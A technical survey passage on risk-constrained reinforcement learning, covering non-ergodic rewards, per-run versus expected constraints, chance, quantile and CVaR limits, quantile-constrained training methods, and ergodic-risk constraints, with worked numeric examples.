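Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested whether a learning agent would adopt a policy that yields high wealth on average but little in a typical run. They trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When they instead rewarded the agent for increases in the logarithm of its wealth, the median rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883.

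On those 100 runs, the first policy looks worse even by its own standard, the mean. But when the researchers ran it a million times, its mean was about 48,000, three times that of the cautious policy. The 100 runs had missed the rare, very high results. A test of that size would usually also miss a cost that is enormous in rare runs, which is dangerous because the agent's average cost would look much lower than it is.

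The logarithm works here because it turns multiplication into addition. When nobody knows how the rewards behave, Baumann and colleagues estimate a suitable transformation from data. They measure how the size of the agent's gains and losses depends on its total so far, then rescale the total so that the steps have roughly constant size. In the coin game this gave a median of about 17,500. They also tried the method on two standard control tasks, changing the length of a pole or a robot arm's link between training and testing. Rescaling helped a little with the pole, and only the agent trained on rescaled rewards succeeded with the arm.

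Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, train an agent without the separate transformation. The agent maximises a weighted mix of the expected discounted reward and the growth rate over time, with the growth rate estimated from a sliding window of recent rewards. Another approach gives the agent the same choice many times within one training episode, so that its training reflects how gains and losses compound. All three remedies have worked only in fairly simple settings. The learned transformation needs a complete record of a run before each update, and the sliding-window method works only with discrete actions.

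### Is expected value the culprit?

Peters uses examples like the coin game to criticise expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) defend the theory in the supplement to *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*. Expected utility allows an extra unit of wealth to matter less to someone who already has a lot, so it does not require maximising expected money. In the coin game, an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth will stake exactly a quarter of that wealth.

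The best stake depends on the utility function. With the square root of wealth as utility, it is a half, at which the typical run doesn't grow at all. With minus one over wealth, it is about an eighth. The argument from growth over time favours the logarithm, and it is a good argument for an owner who will play for a very long time with one agent's money. It is much weaker for someone who plays three rounds, or for a company that pools the wealth of thousands of copies after each round and redistributes it. If the copies' coins are independent, the pool grows by almost 5% a round when every copy stakes everything.

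Both sides lead to the same practical advice for choosing an objective. An agent that maximises the expected value of a compounding quantity will take risks that ruin most single runs, so the designer has to either penalise ruin in the reward or set a separate limit on it.

### Runs that end before the average settles

The theorem concerns endless runs, and a real run may be far too short for its result to apply. Suppose an agent is normally healthy and costs nothing, but at each task a fault starts with probability 1/3,000. While the fault lasts, every task costs 4, and the fault clears with probability 1/1,000 per task. The agent is faulty a quarter of the time in the long run, so its long-run average cost is 1. The agent also passes the check for states without an exit.

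If each deployment starts healthy and handles 1,000 tasks, about 72% of runs never have the fault and have zero cost, while the rest average about 1.6 per task. The average over all runs is about 0.45, less than half the long-run figure. A single run's average eventually settles, but it takes about 1.5 million tasks to become as steady as the average for the queue agent with fresh draws is after 1,000. A tester who sees many short, healthy runs could approve an agent that goes over a budget of 0.5 when it runs for longer.

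Whether a single deployment gets the average depends on how long the run is compared with the time the agent takes to move between its different kinds of behaviour. The average is probably reliable if a typical run includes hundreds of these changes, but if it includes only one or two, the owner should treat the agent as though it could get stuck in one kind of behaviour.

Even a run that is long enough needs an expected cost somewhat below the budget. If the expected cost equals the budget, nearly half of the queue agent's runs with fresh draws go over it, and longer runs reduce the size of the overrun but not the share of runs that go over. With 1,000 tasks, lowering the expected cost to about 0.88 per task reduces that share to about 1%. The agent then works fast on 22% of tasks and loses 0.12 units of reward per task. With 100,000 tasks, an expected cost of about 0.99 per task is low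 enough.

The margin protects the average cost, not the total. After 1,000 tasks at the original budget, the total cost typically differs from its expected value by about 55, and after 100,000 tasks by about 550. Ergodic-risk constraints limit this kind of fluctuation.

### When the number of runs matters

If an agent has an expected cost of 1 per task, the expected cost is 1 for both a single run and the average of a thousand runs, and only the spread differs. The expected costs are equal because expected cost is *linear* in the occupancy measure, meaning it is a weighted sum of the shares. Many other aims are not linear. For example, an owner may want the agent to spread its time evenly over several places or imitate a person's pattern of behaviour, or may care only about the cost above the budget.

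In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mutti and colleagues showed that the usual methods for such aims assume infinitely many runs, whereas in practice the agent may get only one. They studied runs of fixed length and suggested that the difference between one run and infinitely many would fade if the runs were endless. In *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) proved that the difference often remains.

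Let f be the function that scores the shares of time, with lower scores better. We can run K copies, average their shares, apply f and take the expectation. Or we can apply f to the expected shares, which amounts to using infinitely many copies. If f is linear, both methods give the same number. If f is *convex*, which means that its value at an average of two points is never more than the average of its values at those points, the expected score from K copies is at least as high as the score from infinitely many.

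Santos and colleagues' example has a start state and two traps. The agent picks a trap and stays there forever, and f is the sum of the squared shares, which is lowest when the agent divides its time equally. Suppose the agent picks by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the expected shares are 1/2 and 1/2, with a score of 1/2. But a single run spends all its time in one trap and scores 1. With K runs, the expected score is

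1/2 + 1/(2K),

which gives 0.75 for two runs and 0.55 for ten. Making the runs longer changes nothing.

Santos and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on this gap for long-run averages when f is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. The bound is proportional to 1/K and sums one term for each set of states in which runs can get stuck. Each term contains p(1 − p), where p is the probability of ending in that set. The bound is therefore largest when the outcome is most uncertain, and zero when every run ends in the same set. In the two-trap example it equals the true gap, 1/(2K).

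The table shows when the expected score of a fixed stationary policy depends on the number of runs.

| Objective | Discounted | Long-run average, unichain | Long-run average, multichain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as expected cost | no | no | no |
| Non-linear | in general, yes | no, if f is continuous and bounded | in general, yes |

With discounting, a single run's result can differ from the average even in unichain problems, because the first few steps carry much of the weight and the run samples them only once. For discounted problems, Santos and colleagues bound the likely error from K runs by a term that shrinks with 1/√K plus one that shrinks as the runs get longer. Longer runs reduce only the second term, so they can't make up for having too few runs.

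In their experiments, the researchers added a little noise that let the agent jump from any state to any other. This made every problem unichain, and the gap disappeared for long-run averages, because an endless run has time to use even a very unlikely exit. A real run may end before that happens, so a small chance of escape is a weak reason to trust a single deployment.

A budget creates this problem whenever the owner minds overspending more than underspending. If the queue agent draws once at the start and then works fast in a quarter of runs, the expected excess over the budget for a single copy is 3/4 of a unit per task. For the average across 100 copies, it is about 0.07 of a unit. The agent may therefore suit a company with a hundred copies but not a customer with one.

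An agent can also plan for a single run. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) show in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that the agent generally has to remember how it has spent its time so far. For instance, if it should divide its time evenly between two rooms, it can go to the one where it has spent less time. With this memory, it doesn't need to randomise. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, but in nearly all of their tests, a method that searches ahead from the agent's current position did better than the best policy for infinitely many runs. The method needs a simulator, and its record of past time shares may become too large when there are many states.

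### Limiting the average of each run

A designer can set the limit on individual runs rather than on the expected average. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives*, explain the difference with a file server. A user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, which is a reasonable measure for the server's administrator. But no user gets that speed, so a user would rather know the chance of getting at least, say, 1,500. Brázdil and colleagues use the term *expectation* objective for a requirement on the expected average, and *satisfaction* objective for a requirement on the probability that a run's average is good enough.

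Meeting a target on average across deployments and meeting it in each deployment need different kinds of policy. Suppose an agent can stay in one room forever or move to another from which it can't return, and we want the expected long-run share of time in each to be 1/2. An agent without memory can't do this, because if it has any fixed chance of leaving at each step, it will eventually leave and its long-run share of time in the second room will be 1. A deterministic agent can't do it either, because it always leaves or always stays. The agent has to toss a coin once and remember the result. Brázdil and colleagues prove that two memory states are always enough for expectation objectives if the agent can also randomise when it updates its memory.

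The coin toss meets the expectation objective, but each run spends all its time in one room. No policy can make a single run spend half its time in each room, so none can meet the matching satisfaction objective.

If the agent can go back and forth, each run can split its time equally between the rooms, but an exact split may take unlimited memory. Suppose each move between the rooms uses up a step. An agent that moves with probability 0.01 at each step needs no memory and spends 49.5% of its time in each room and 1% moving. To reach 50% exactly, its stays must get longer and longer, so that the share of time it spends moving goes to zero. Brázdil and colleagues prove that, in general, randomised policies without memory can come as close as we like to any achievable satisfaction objective, though they may not meet it exactly. When the objective is to stay within a budget, allowing a small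 margin avoids the need for extra memory.

Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, combine the two kinds of objective. One of their examples is a vendor who wants the highest expected profit but must almost surely keep the frequency of sending out catalogues below a limit. They solve such problems with a single linear programme. It first finds the largest sets of states within which the agent can move around freely and stay forever. It then imposes the limit inside each set C separately:

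Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d Σ x(s, a), with both sums over the states and actions in C.

The ordinary programme has only one such limit for all the sets together, so a low cost in one set can offset a high cost in another.

Suppose each run of the queue agent is assigned to site A or site B with equal probability and stays there. Site A has only type A tasks, on which working fast adds 4 to the reward and costs 4. Site B has only type B tasks, on which working fast adds 3 and costs 1. The budget is 0.5 per task. Under a limit on expected cost, the agent does best by always working fast at site B and never at site A, which gives an average reward of 7.5. Runs at site B then cost 1 per task, twice the budget. Under a limit on each run, the agent works fast on half the tasks at site B and an eighth of those at site A, and the average reward falls to 7. If both types of task arrived mixed in one queue,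 every run could achieve a reward of 7.5 within budget, so the loss comes entirely from splitting the task types between sites.

The guarantee may also need to hold only with some probability below one. For example, an investor might maximise the expected long-run return while requiring the actual long-run return to be non-negative with probability at least 95%. Chatterjee and colleagues find that an agent maximising and guaranteeing the same quantity in this way may need both memory and randomisation. If the guarantee must hold with probability one, a deterministic policy without memory is enough.

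Operations researchers were studying the strict version, the sample-path constraint, in the late 1980s. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan find that these constraints are equivalent to limits on expected average cost for some classes of MDP, but that in many problems the two allow different policies and have different optimal ones. Their later paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, covers runs that can end in separate sets of states. In that setting, if any policy meets the limit, then for any margin, however small, some stationary policy also meets it and comes within that margin of the best reward.

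Sometimes no policy can keep every run within the limit. In Kallenberg's three-state example, the limit on the share of time spent in state 2 is one half, but some runs start there and can never leave. An owner who starts by trying to apply the limit to every run finds this out before deployment, and can then change the starting conditions or provide a way out of state 2.

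## Limiting bad outcomes instead of the average

Let C be the total cost of one run. C varies between runs because the agent's surroundings are random, and its policy may be random too. An expected-cost constraint limits only the mean of C, but an owner can also limit how often C is high, or how high it can go.

### The constraints

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run's cost exceeds a stated level b:

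P(C > b) ≤ δ.

With b = 10 and δ = 5%, at most one run in twenty may cost more than 10.

A *quantile constraint* states the same requirement in terms of cost instead of probability. The 95% quantile is the lowest cost x for which at least 95% of runs cost x or less, and the constraint requires this quantile to be at most b. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent meets this constraint exactly when it meets the chance constraint with δ = 5%. In finance, the quantile is called value at risk.

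*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst stated fraction α of outcomes. The general formula is

CVaR = min over q of [ q + E[max(C − q, 0)] / α ].

The best q is the quantile that cuts off the worst fraction α, and the second term adds the average amount by which the costs in that fraction exceed q. Banks and insurers first used such measures to decide how much money to hold against losses. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, lists other names for CVaR, including superquantile and expected shortfall. Some papers write the worst tenth as 0.1 and others as 0.9. A designer who confuses the two conventions will limit the average of the worst nine tenths, which is usually close to the mean.

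An *almost-sure constraint* requires C ≤ b in every run, apart from runs of probability zero.

McMahan also lists *anytime* versions of the expected-cost, chance and almost-sure constraints, which limit the running total after every step. If costs are never negative, the running total is highest at the end, so the anytime version adds no restriction. It matters when the agent can recover costs. For example, an agent that incurs a cost of 12 and later recovers 4 ends at 8, which meets a limit of 10 on the final total but breaks the anytime limit.

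The anytime chance constraint is weaker than it looks because it applies to each step separately. If 5% of runs are over the limit at any one step, but different runs are over it at different steps, far more than 5% may be over it at some point. To make the 5% cover the whole run, the owner has to add to the state a marker recording whether the total has ever exceeded the limit.

### Three costs with the same average

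Suppose three agents each have an expected cost of 1 per run. The first always costs 1. The second costs 4 in a quarter of runs and nothing in the rest. The third costs 100 in one run in a hundred and nothing in the rest.

| Cost of a run | Mean | Chance of exceeding 10 | 95% quantile | Average of the worst tenth | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 with probability 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
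| 100 with probability 1/100 | 1 | 1% | 0 | 10 | 100 |

All three agents meet a limit of 5% on the chance of exceeding 10. The third breaks a limit of 5 on the average of the worst tenth of runs, because that tenth is made up of 1% of all runs at 100 and 9% at 0, for an average of 10. It also breaks an almost-sure limit of 10.

The third agent has the lowest 95% quantile of the three. If the chance of exceeding 3 were limited to 5%, the second agent would fail and the third would pass. A chance constraint doesn't take the size of an overrun into account, so the third agent would still pass if its rare cost were a million.

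CVaR does depend on the size of the worst costs, but averaging over too large a fraction of runs can hide differences between agents. Over the worst hundredth of runs, the third agent's cost averages 100 and the second's averages 4. Over the worst half, both average 2. A designer worried about disasters in 1% of runs should therefore choose a fraction not much larger than 1%.

A common shortcut is to define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the quantile. This is right for continuous distributions, which Jung and colleagues assume in their proofs, but it can be badly wrong for discrete ones. The third agent's 90% quantile is 0, and every run costs 0 or more, so the shortcut averages all the runs and gives 1 instead of 10.

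An expected-cost limit gives some protection against bad runs if costs are never negative. With a limit of 1, at most a tenth of runs can cost 10 or more, and the worst tenth cannot average more than 10. To guarantee that at most 5% of runs cost 10 or more, the owner would have to halve the limit to 0.5, which would rule out all three agents, including the one that always costs 1.

For the same fraction of runs, CVaR is never below the quantile. An agent whose worst 5% of runs have an average cost of at most 10 therefore also exceeds 10 in at most 5% of runs. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurance company setting a premium needs CVaR, while a company developing self-driving cars needs the quantile, because it has to guarantee a probability of accidents. The quantile is enough if all accidents are about equally bad. If some are much worse than others, the car company probably needs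 a limit on CVaR as well.

### Chance constraints and randomised policies

A chance constraint becomes an expected-cost constraint once the state includes the cost so far. The designer adds a second cost that is 1 if the run ends with a total above b and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of an overrun. The linear programme and the bound on randomisation then apply as before, so one chance constraint requires at most one extra action in the enlarged problem.

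However, the enlarged problem can have a very large number of states, because it needs a separate one for every total the agent might have reached. McMahan notes that finding a policy that meets a chance constraint is NP-hard in general, even if the agent is allowed to randomise.

Suppose a bold plan earns 10 and overruns in 10% of runs, and a careful plan earns 6 and never overruns. If the limit on overruns is 5%, the agent does best by flipping a fair coin to choose a plan, which earns 8 on average and overruns in exactly 5% of runs. But a customer whose run uses the bold plan has a 10% chance of an overrun, which is twice the limit.

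The queue agent can exploit a chance constraint in a more extreme way. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks and its total cost may exceed 1,000 in at most 5% of runs. The best deterministic policy works fast on 250 tasks and earns 7 per task. A randomised agent can follow this policy in 95% of runs and work fast on every task in the other 5%, because the constraint doesn't limit how far those runs exceed 1,000. This raises its average reward to 7.15 per task, but one run in twenty costs 4,000, four times the limit.

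Limiting the average cost of the worst 5% of runs (the CVaR) to 1,000 removes this incentive. The mean cost can't exceed the CVaR, and each unit of cost in this queue adds one unit of reward, so no policy can earn more than the 7 per task that the deterministic policy already earns.

### CVaR limits and limits on every run

If the agent only has to make CVaR as low as possible, choosing between policies at random never helps. For a fixed q, the expression inside the CVaR formula is an average, so its value for a mix of two policies is the weighted average of its values for each. CVaR is the minimum of this expression over all q. The minimum for a mix uses one q for both policies, while the minimum for each policy alone can use a different q, so the CVaR of the mix is at least the weighted average of the two CVaRs. A function with this property is called *concave*.

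For example, the second and third agents have average costs of 4 and 10 over their worst tenths of runs. If a fair coin decides which of them handles each run, 0.5% of runs cost 100 and 12.5% cost 4. The worst tenth then averages 8.8, which is above the midpoint of 7 and more than twice the 4 from always using the second agent.

Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, prove that deterministic policies are enough when an agent minimises, at each step, the CVaR of the immediate cost plus the risk of what follows. This objective differs from the CVaR of the run's total cost, and the difference matters when the agent re-plans.

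Randomising can help, however, when the goal is to maximise reward under a CVaR limit. Suppose a bold plan earns 10 and has the third agent's costs, a careful plan earns 6 and costs nothing, and the average cost of the worst tenth of runs may be at most 5. The bold plan breaks the limit. Choosing between the plans with a fair coin halves the probability of the cost of 100, which lowers the CVaR to exactly 5, and earns 8 on average.

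Concavity can make randomising less useful. Suppose the bold plan has the second agent's costs instead, so its worst tenth of runs averages 4, and the limit on that average is 2. Although the limit is half the bold plan's average, the agent can use the plan in only 20% of runs, for an average reward of 6.8. If it used the plan half the time, 12.5% of runs would cost 4, and the worst tenth would still average 4.

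To compute the best policy under a CVaR limit b, we can try different values of q. For each one, the limit becomes

E[max(C − q, 0)] ≤ α(b − q),

which is an expected-cost constraint on the excess over q. With the cost so far in the state, we can solve each of these problems by linear programming and keep the best solution.

Almost-sure limits, including the anytime kind, apply to every run separately, so the agent does not need to randomise. If the cost of each action is known in advance, McMahan gives a direct way to find the best policy under an anytime limit. Let V(s, c) be the highest expected future reward from state s when the agent has already spent c. Then, at each step,

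V(s, c) = max over a with c + c(s, a) ≤ b of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′, c + c(s, a)) ],

where V on the right refers to the next step. This is the Bellman equation for a run of fixed length, without the actions that would exceed the limit. If no action is left in some state, its value is minus infinity, so the agent also avoids any action that might lead there.

### A risk measure that a coin lowers

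With some risk measures, choosing between options by coin flip can lower the risk, even when there is no reward to consider. *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes* (Cheng and Jaimungal, 2022) gives an example with two options. Option A costs 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Option B costs 1.4 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The risk is the higher of two scores. The first score is 0.8 times the mean cost plus 0.2 times the average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes, and the second is the average cost over the worst half.

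| Choice | First score | Second score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Option B | 0.84 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Fair coin | 1.12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With the fair coin, a run costs 5 with probability 0.05 and 1.4 with probability 0.25, so the mean cost is 0.6. The worst tenth of runs averages (0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 1.4) / 0.1 = 3.2, so the first score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 1.12. The worst half includes all the runs with a cost, so it averages 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. Choosing B with probability 5/12 instead of 1/2 makes the two scores equal and lowers the risk slightly, to about 1.17.

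Each score is concave, so choosing between A and B by coin toss cannot lower either score below its value for the better option. But A is high on the first score and B is high on the second, so the coin toss moves both scores towards the middle before we take the higher one. The result can be lower than for either option alone, because the higher of two concave functions need not be concave.

Cheng and Jaimungal explain this as a game against an opponent who picks the score. The opponent knows the coin's probabilities but has to pick before seeing how it lands. If the opponent could see the result first, the risk would be 1.4 each time and tossing the coin would not help. Such a measure can be reasonable for an owner who isn't sure which of two kinds of risk matters more and wants protection against the worse one. In their self-driving car example, Cheng and Jaimungal instead use a single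 weighted average of CVaRs, because deterministic policies are then enough and the car drives more predictably.

### When a random decision reduces risk

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, study in general when randomising can reduce risk. When the probabilities are known, they find two cases in which it can't. In the first, choosing randomly between two options is never less risky than taking the less risky of the two, which holds for CVaR and most other common risk measures. In the second, the decision-maker can choose any blend of the available options, and the risk of a blend is never more than the weighted average of the options' risks. A blend is then at least as good as the corresponding random choice.

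In one of their examples, which falls outside these cases, a randomised policy does better than picking any single project. A manager has to pick one of five projects, each with a low and a high value, in millions of dollars, that are equally likely. The manager wants to minimise a risk score, which is minus the mean value plus the average squared shortfall below the mean. Project 2 has the lowest score of any single project, −0.53. Project 1 is worth 0.45 or 0.59 and scores −0.52, while project 4 is worth −0.10 or 5.39 and scores 1.13. The best policy picks project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19%, and it scores −0.69.

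The coin helps because it lowers the mean, which is the benchmark for measuring shortfalls. Project 4 on its own has a mean of about 2.65, so its low outcome falls about 2.75 short. The mix has a mean of 0.92, so the same outcome falls only 1.02 short. Squaring the shortfalls makes the difference much larger. But a manager who draws project 4 still faces the same two outcomes.

This score is also a questionable guide to risk. It ranks a certain value of 0 above a free ticket that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, because the ticket scores −5 + 12.5 = 7.5 and lower scores are better. If the manager could buy 81% of project 1 and 19% of project 4, the score would be about −0.79, which is better than the coin's, but the manager in the example has to take a whole project, just as the queue agent has to work either fast or carefully.

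A randomised policy can also be best under some better-behaved risk measures. Çavuş and Ruszczyński use the mean cost plus the average amount by which the cost exceeds the mean, which never ranks an option as riskier when all its costs are lower. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, a patient can wait for an organ transplant, with a 0.118% chance of dying each month, or have it now, with a 9.2% chance of dying but possibly a longer life afterwards. A patient who maximises expected length of life waits indefinitely. Under the risk measure, the best deterministic policy is to have the transplant at once, and the best randomised policy is to have it with probability 1.27% each month.

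The randomised policy gains little. Calculated from the published numbers, the risk-adjusted length of life is about 425 months with an immediate transplant, 424 with indefinite waiting and 428 with the randomised policy. Çavuş and Ruszczyński explain that the long wait dilutes the risk of the operation. This happens mainly because the measure assesses risk one month at a time. Most of the risk is only postponed, since about 92% of patients still reach the operation and about 8.4% of all patients die in it, compared with 9.2% if everyone has it immediately.

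Randomising helps much more often when the probabilities are unknown. In a game that Delage and colleagues describe, an urn contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. The player names a colour and draws a ball, losing a dollar if it has that colour and winning a dollar otherwise. Whichever colour the player names, every ball might have that colour, so in the worst case the player is certain to lose. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour makes the chance of winning one half for any mix of balls. In slides with the same title, Wiesemann, Delage and Kuhn (2017) extend the game to K colours, where naming one at random reduces the chance of losing to 1/K.

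Delage and colleagues generalise the urn example. They prove that for any risk measure that assumes the worst about unknown probabilities and satisfies a mild continuity condition, there is a problem in which a randomised decision beats every deterministic one. The proof doesn't show that randomising helps in every problem with such a risk measure.

### Training under a quantile constraint

Training an agent under a quantile constraint is harder than training it under an expected-cost constraint. The expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs of each step, so a learning algorithm can estimate how each action changes it, but a quantile of the total cost is generally not the sum of the quantiles for each step.

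Jung and colleagues introduced the first method for this kind of training, quantile-constrained policy optimisation (QCPO). It adds an artificial cost to each step so that the expected total of the real and artificial costs comes close to the quantile. Ordinary primal-dual training can then optimise the policy. The artificial costs depend on the policy, so the algorithm computes them for the previous policy and changes the policy only slightly at each update. The proofs assume that each action leads to a predictable next state and that the distribution of total costs is smooth.

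To calculate the artificial costs, the algorithm needs the shape of the *tail*, the part of the distribution with the highest costs. QCPO trains a network to predict several quantiles and fits a curve to the four highest. The curve is a Weibull distribution,

P(C > x) = exp(−(x/β)^k),

where β sets the scale and k sets how quickly high costs become rare. An earlier method, WCSAC, limits CVaR instead. It estimates only the mean and variance of the cost and treats the distribution as normal, which fixes how quickly the tail falls.

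That assumption can make the estimated risk too high or too low. The agent that incurs a cost of 100 in one run in a hundred has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of about 9.95. A normal distribution with these values gives an average cost of 18.5 for the worst tenth of runs, when the true average is 10, and 27.5 for the worst hundredth, when the true average is 100. A Weibull curve is more flexible, but it would not help here, because every point available for the fit is 0 unless the network predicts quantiles above 99%.

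Jung and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks in which a simulated robot must reach a series of goals. The robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which it touches a wrong object. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 15. An agent trained to keep its average cost at 15 did so, but exceeded 15 in about 35% of runs. QCPO kept the share of runs that exceeded the limit close to its targets of 10% and 20% on all three tasks. WCSAC met its targets only on the simplest task, although a correctly estimated CVaR limit would have been stricter than the quantile limit.

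*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) presents TQPO, a method that takes the quantile directly from each batch of sampled costs, without fitting a curve, and smooths it over successive batches. To lower the quantile, the agent has to make costs below the quantile's current value more likely. The exact gradient also depends on the probability density at the quantile, but TQPO leaves this density out because it is positive and changes only the length of the step.

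TQPO also changes the step size for updating the multiplier. Early in training, the quantile may be several times the limit, which drives the multiplier up quickly. The multiplier can then fall only slowly, because the quantile can't be negative and so is never below the limit by more than the limit itself. Without this change, the agent would stay overcautious for a long time. TQPO uses a small step size for increases and a large one for decreases when most of the recent quantiles have been above the limit, and the reverse when most have been below it. With the suggested settings, the step size for decreases starts out about ten times as large as the one for increases.

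The table compares the two methods on nearly the same three tasks, again with a cost limit of 15. Each cell gives the average reward and the share of runs within the limit.

| Task and required share | QCPO | TQPO |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 90% | 8.6, 92% | 16.1, 89% |
| Simple, 95% | 2.1, 97% | 14.2, 95% |
| Moving goals, 90% | 10.0, 91% | 14.4, 90% |
| Moving goals, 95% | 3.5, 97% | 12.5, 94% |
| Moving obstacles, 90% | 0.33, 92% | 0.77, 90% |
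| Moving obstacles, 95% | −1.43, 94% | −0.66, 93% |

TQPO earns more but is slightly less safe in all six cases, and in three of them it falls one or two percentage points short of the requirement. The lower safety may account for some of the extra reward. However, on the simple task at 95%, TQPO without the adjusted step sizes earned 10.3 with 96% of runs within the limit, so better estimates of the quantile seem to account for much of the gain there. On the task with moving goals, the same version earned only 5.3, and most of the gain came from the step sizes. An agent trained on expected cost stayed within the limit in fewer than 70% of runs.

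Both papers define the policy as a function of the current state, without the cost so far. The best policy under a chance constraint generally needs that cost too. A robot that has touched 15 wrong objects should be very careful to avoid another, but once it has touched 16 it has exceeded the limit, and further touches don't affect the constraint. Giving the agent the running total might therefore earn more reward, but the agent could also learn to ignore safety after exceeding the limit. An owner who doesn't want that should also limit CVaR.

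The experiments cover limits of 5% to 20% on the frequency of overruns, and rarer overruns are much harder to train for. A batch of 100 runs contains only about five beyond the 95% quantile, which is few for estimating a gradient. If a cost occurs in one run in a hundred, more than a third of such batches would contain no example of it, and the measured cost would be zero. If near misses are more common than accidents, the designer can assign a cost to near misses and limit that instead, provided that avoiding them makes accidents less likely.

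## Limiting long-run fluctuation with ergodic-risk constraints

An agent that works indefinitely has no final total cost to limit, and the typical gap between its running total and the expected value keeps growing. For the queue agent with fresh draws, this gap grows with the square root of the number of tasks. Dividing the gap by that square root gives a quantity whose spread stabilises, so a designer can limit that spread. Talebi and Li (2025), in *Ergodic-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this for automatic controllers, such as those that keep an aircraft steady, and call the limit an ergodic-risk constraint. An older method with a similar name, ergodic risk-sensitive control, averages an exponential of the cost instead.

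### Adding up the surprises

Let g_t be the cost at step t. Talebi and Li compare it with the best forecast from everything that happened up to the step before, and keep the difference:

C_t = g_t − E[g_t | history up to step t − 1].

We can call C_t the *surprise* at step t. It is positive when the step costs more than the forecast, and it averages zero whatever the history. They then add up the surprises and divide by the square root of time:

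(C₁ + C₂ + … + C_t) / √t.

Under conditions explained below, the distribution of this quantity approaches a normal distribution with mean zero as t grows. The limit is the *ergodic-risk criterion*. Its variance determines its whole distribution, so a constraint on its CVaR, for example, is equivalent to a constraint on its variance.

Talebi and Li constrain a closely related number, the *asymptotic conditional variance*, which is the expected square of the next surprise given the history, averaged over time. They treat it as an estimate of the criterion's variance that is easier to compute. Surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. In the example below, the asymptotic conditional variance equals the criterion's variance.

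A surprise is a deviation from the forecast cost. With fresh draws, each task in the queue costs 3 more than forecast with probability 1/4 and 1 less with probability 3/4, so the conditional variance is 3. With the timetable, the next cost can always be predicted exactly from the history, so the conditional variance is 0. A limit on surprises therefore favours the timetable, because the coin is the only source of fluctuation in this queue.

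### The same average cost under two kinds of noise

Suppose the state is a single number, a machine's deviation from its target. The next state is 0.5 times the current state plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the cost is the square of the state. In the long run the variance V of the state satisfies V = V/4 + 1, so the average cost is 4/3. This holds for any noise distribution with this mean and variance.

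If the current state is x and the noise is w, the next cost is (0.5x + w)². The forecast is 0.25x² + 1, so the surprise is xw + w² − 1. For noise that is symmetric around zero, the surprise has variance x² + m₄, where m₄ = E[w⁴] − 1. Averaging x² over time gives

conditional variance = 4/3 + m₄.

With Gaussian noise, E[w⁴] is 3, so m₄ is 2 and the conditional variance is about 3.3. Suppose instead that the noise is +10 or −10 with a total probability of 1% and zero otherwise. Its variance is still 1, but E[w⁴] is 100, so the conditional variance is about 100. Talebi and Li's theorem requires noise with a density, so we would have to spread the noise slightly around these three values, which barely changes the figures.

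| | Gaussian noise | Rare shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per step | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Conditional variance of the surprises | 3.3 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of the total cost over 10,000 steps | 243 | 1,336 |
| Runs of 10,000 steps that average more than 1.4 | 0.3% | about 30% |

Both systems satisfy an expected-cost limit of 1.4, and no other expected-cost limit would separate them, because their average costs are equal. The system with Gaussian noise satisfies a limit of 10 on the conditional variance, but the one with shocks does not.

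The standard deviation of the total cost is 4/3 times that of the summed surprises. After a shock, the state halves at every step, so the extra cost falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. A surprise of 100 therefore adds about 133 to the total.

The normal approximation is accurate only for runs long enough to contain many shocks. A run of 100 steps that starts on target has a 37% chance of no shock and no cost, while a single shock raises the average cost to about 1.33. For runs this short, the owner would do better to limit the tail of the total cost directly.

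### Why the limit exists

By the ordinary central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities with the same distribution and a finite variance is approximately normal. The theorem does not apply to surprises, because they are not independent. Under Gaussian noise, the next surprise in the example has variance x² + 2, which is 2 when the machine is on target and 102 when it is 10 away, so one large shock makes the next few surprises larger. Talebi and Li also considered an extended version for such sums, but found that no feedback could meet its conditions unless the noise eventually died out.

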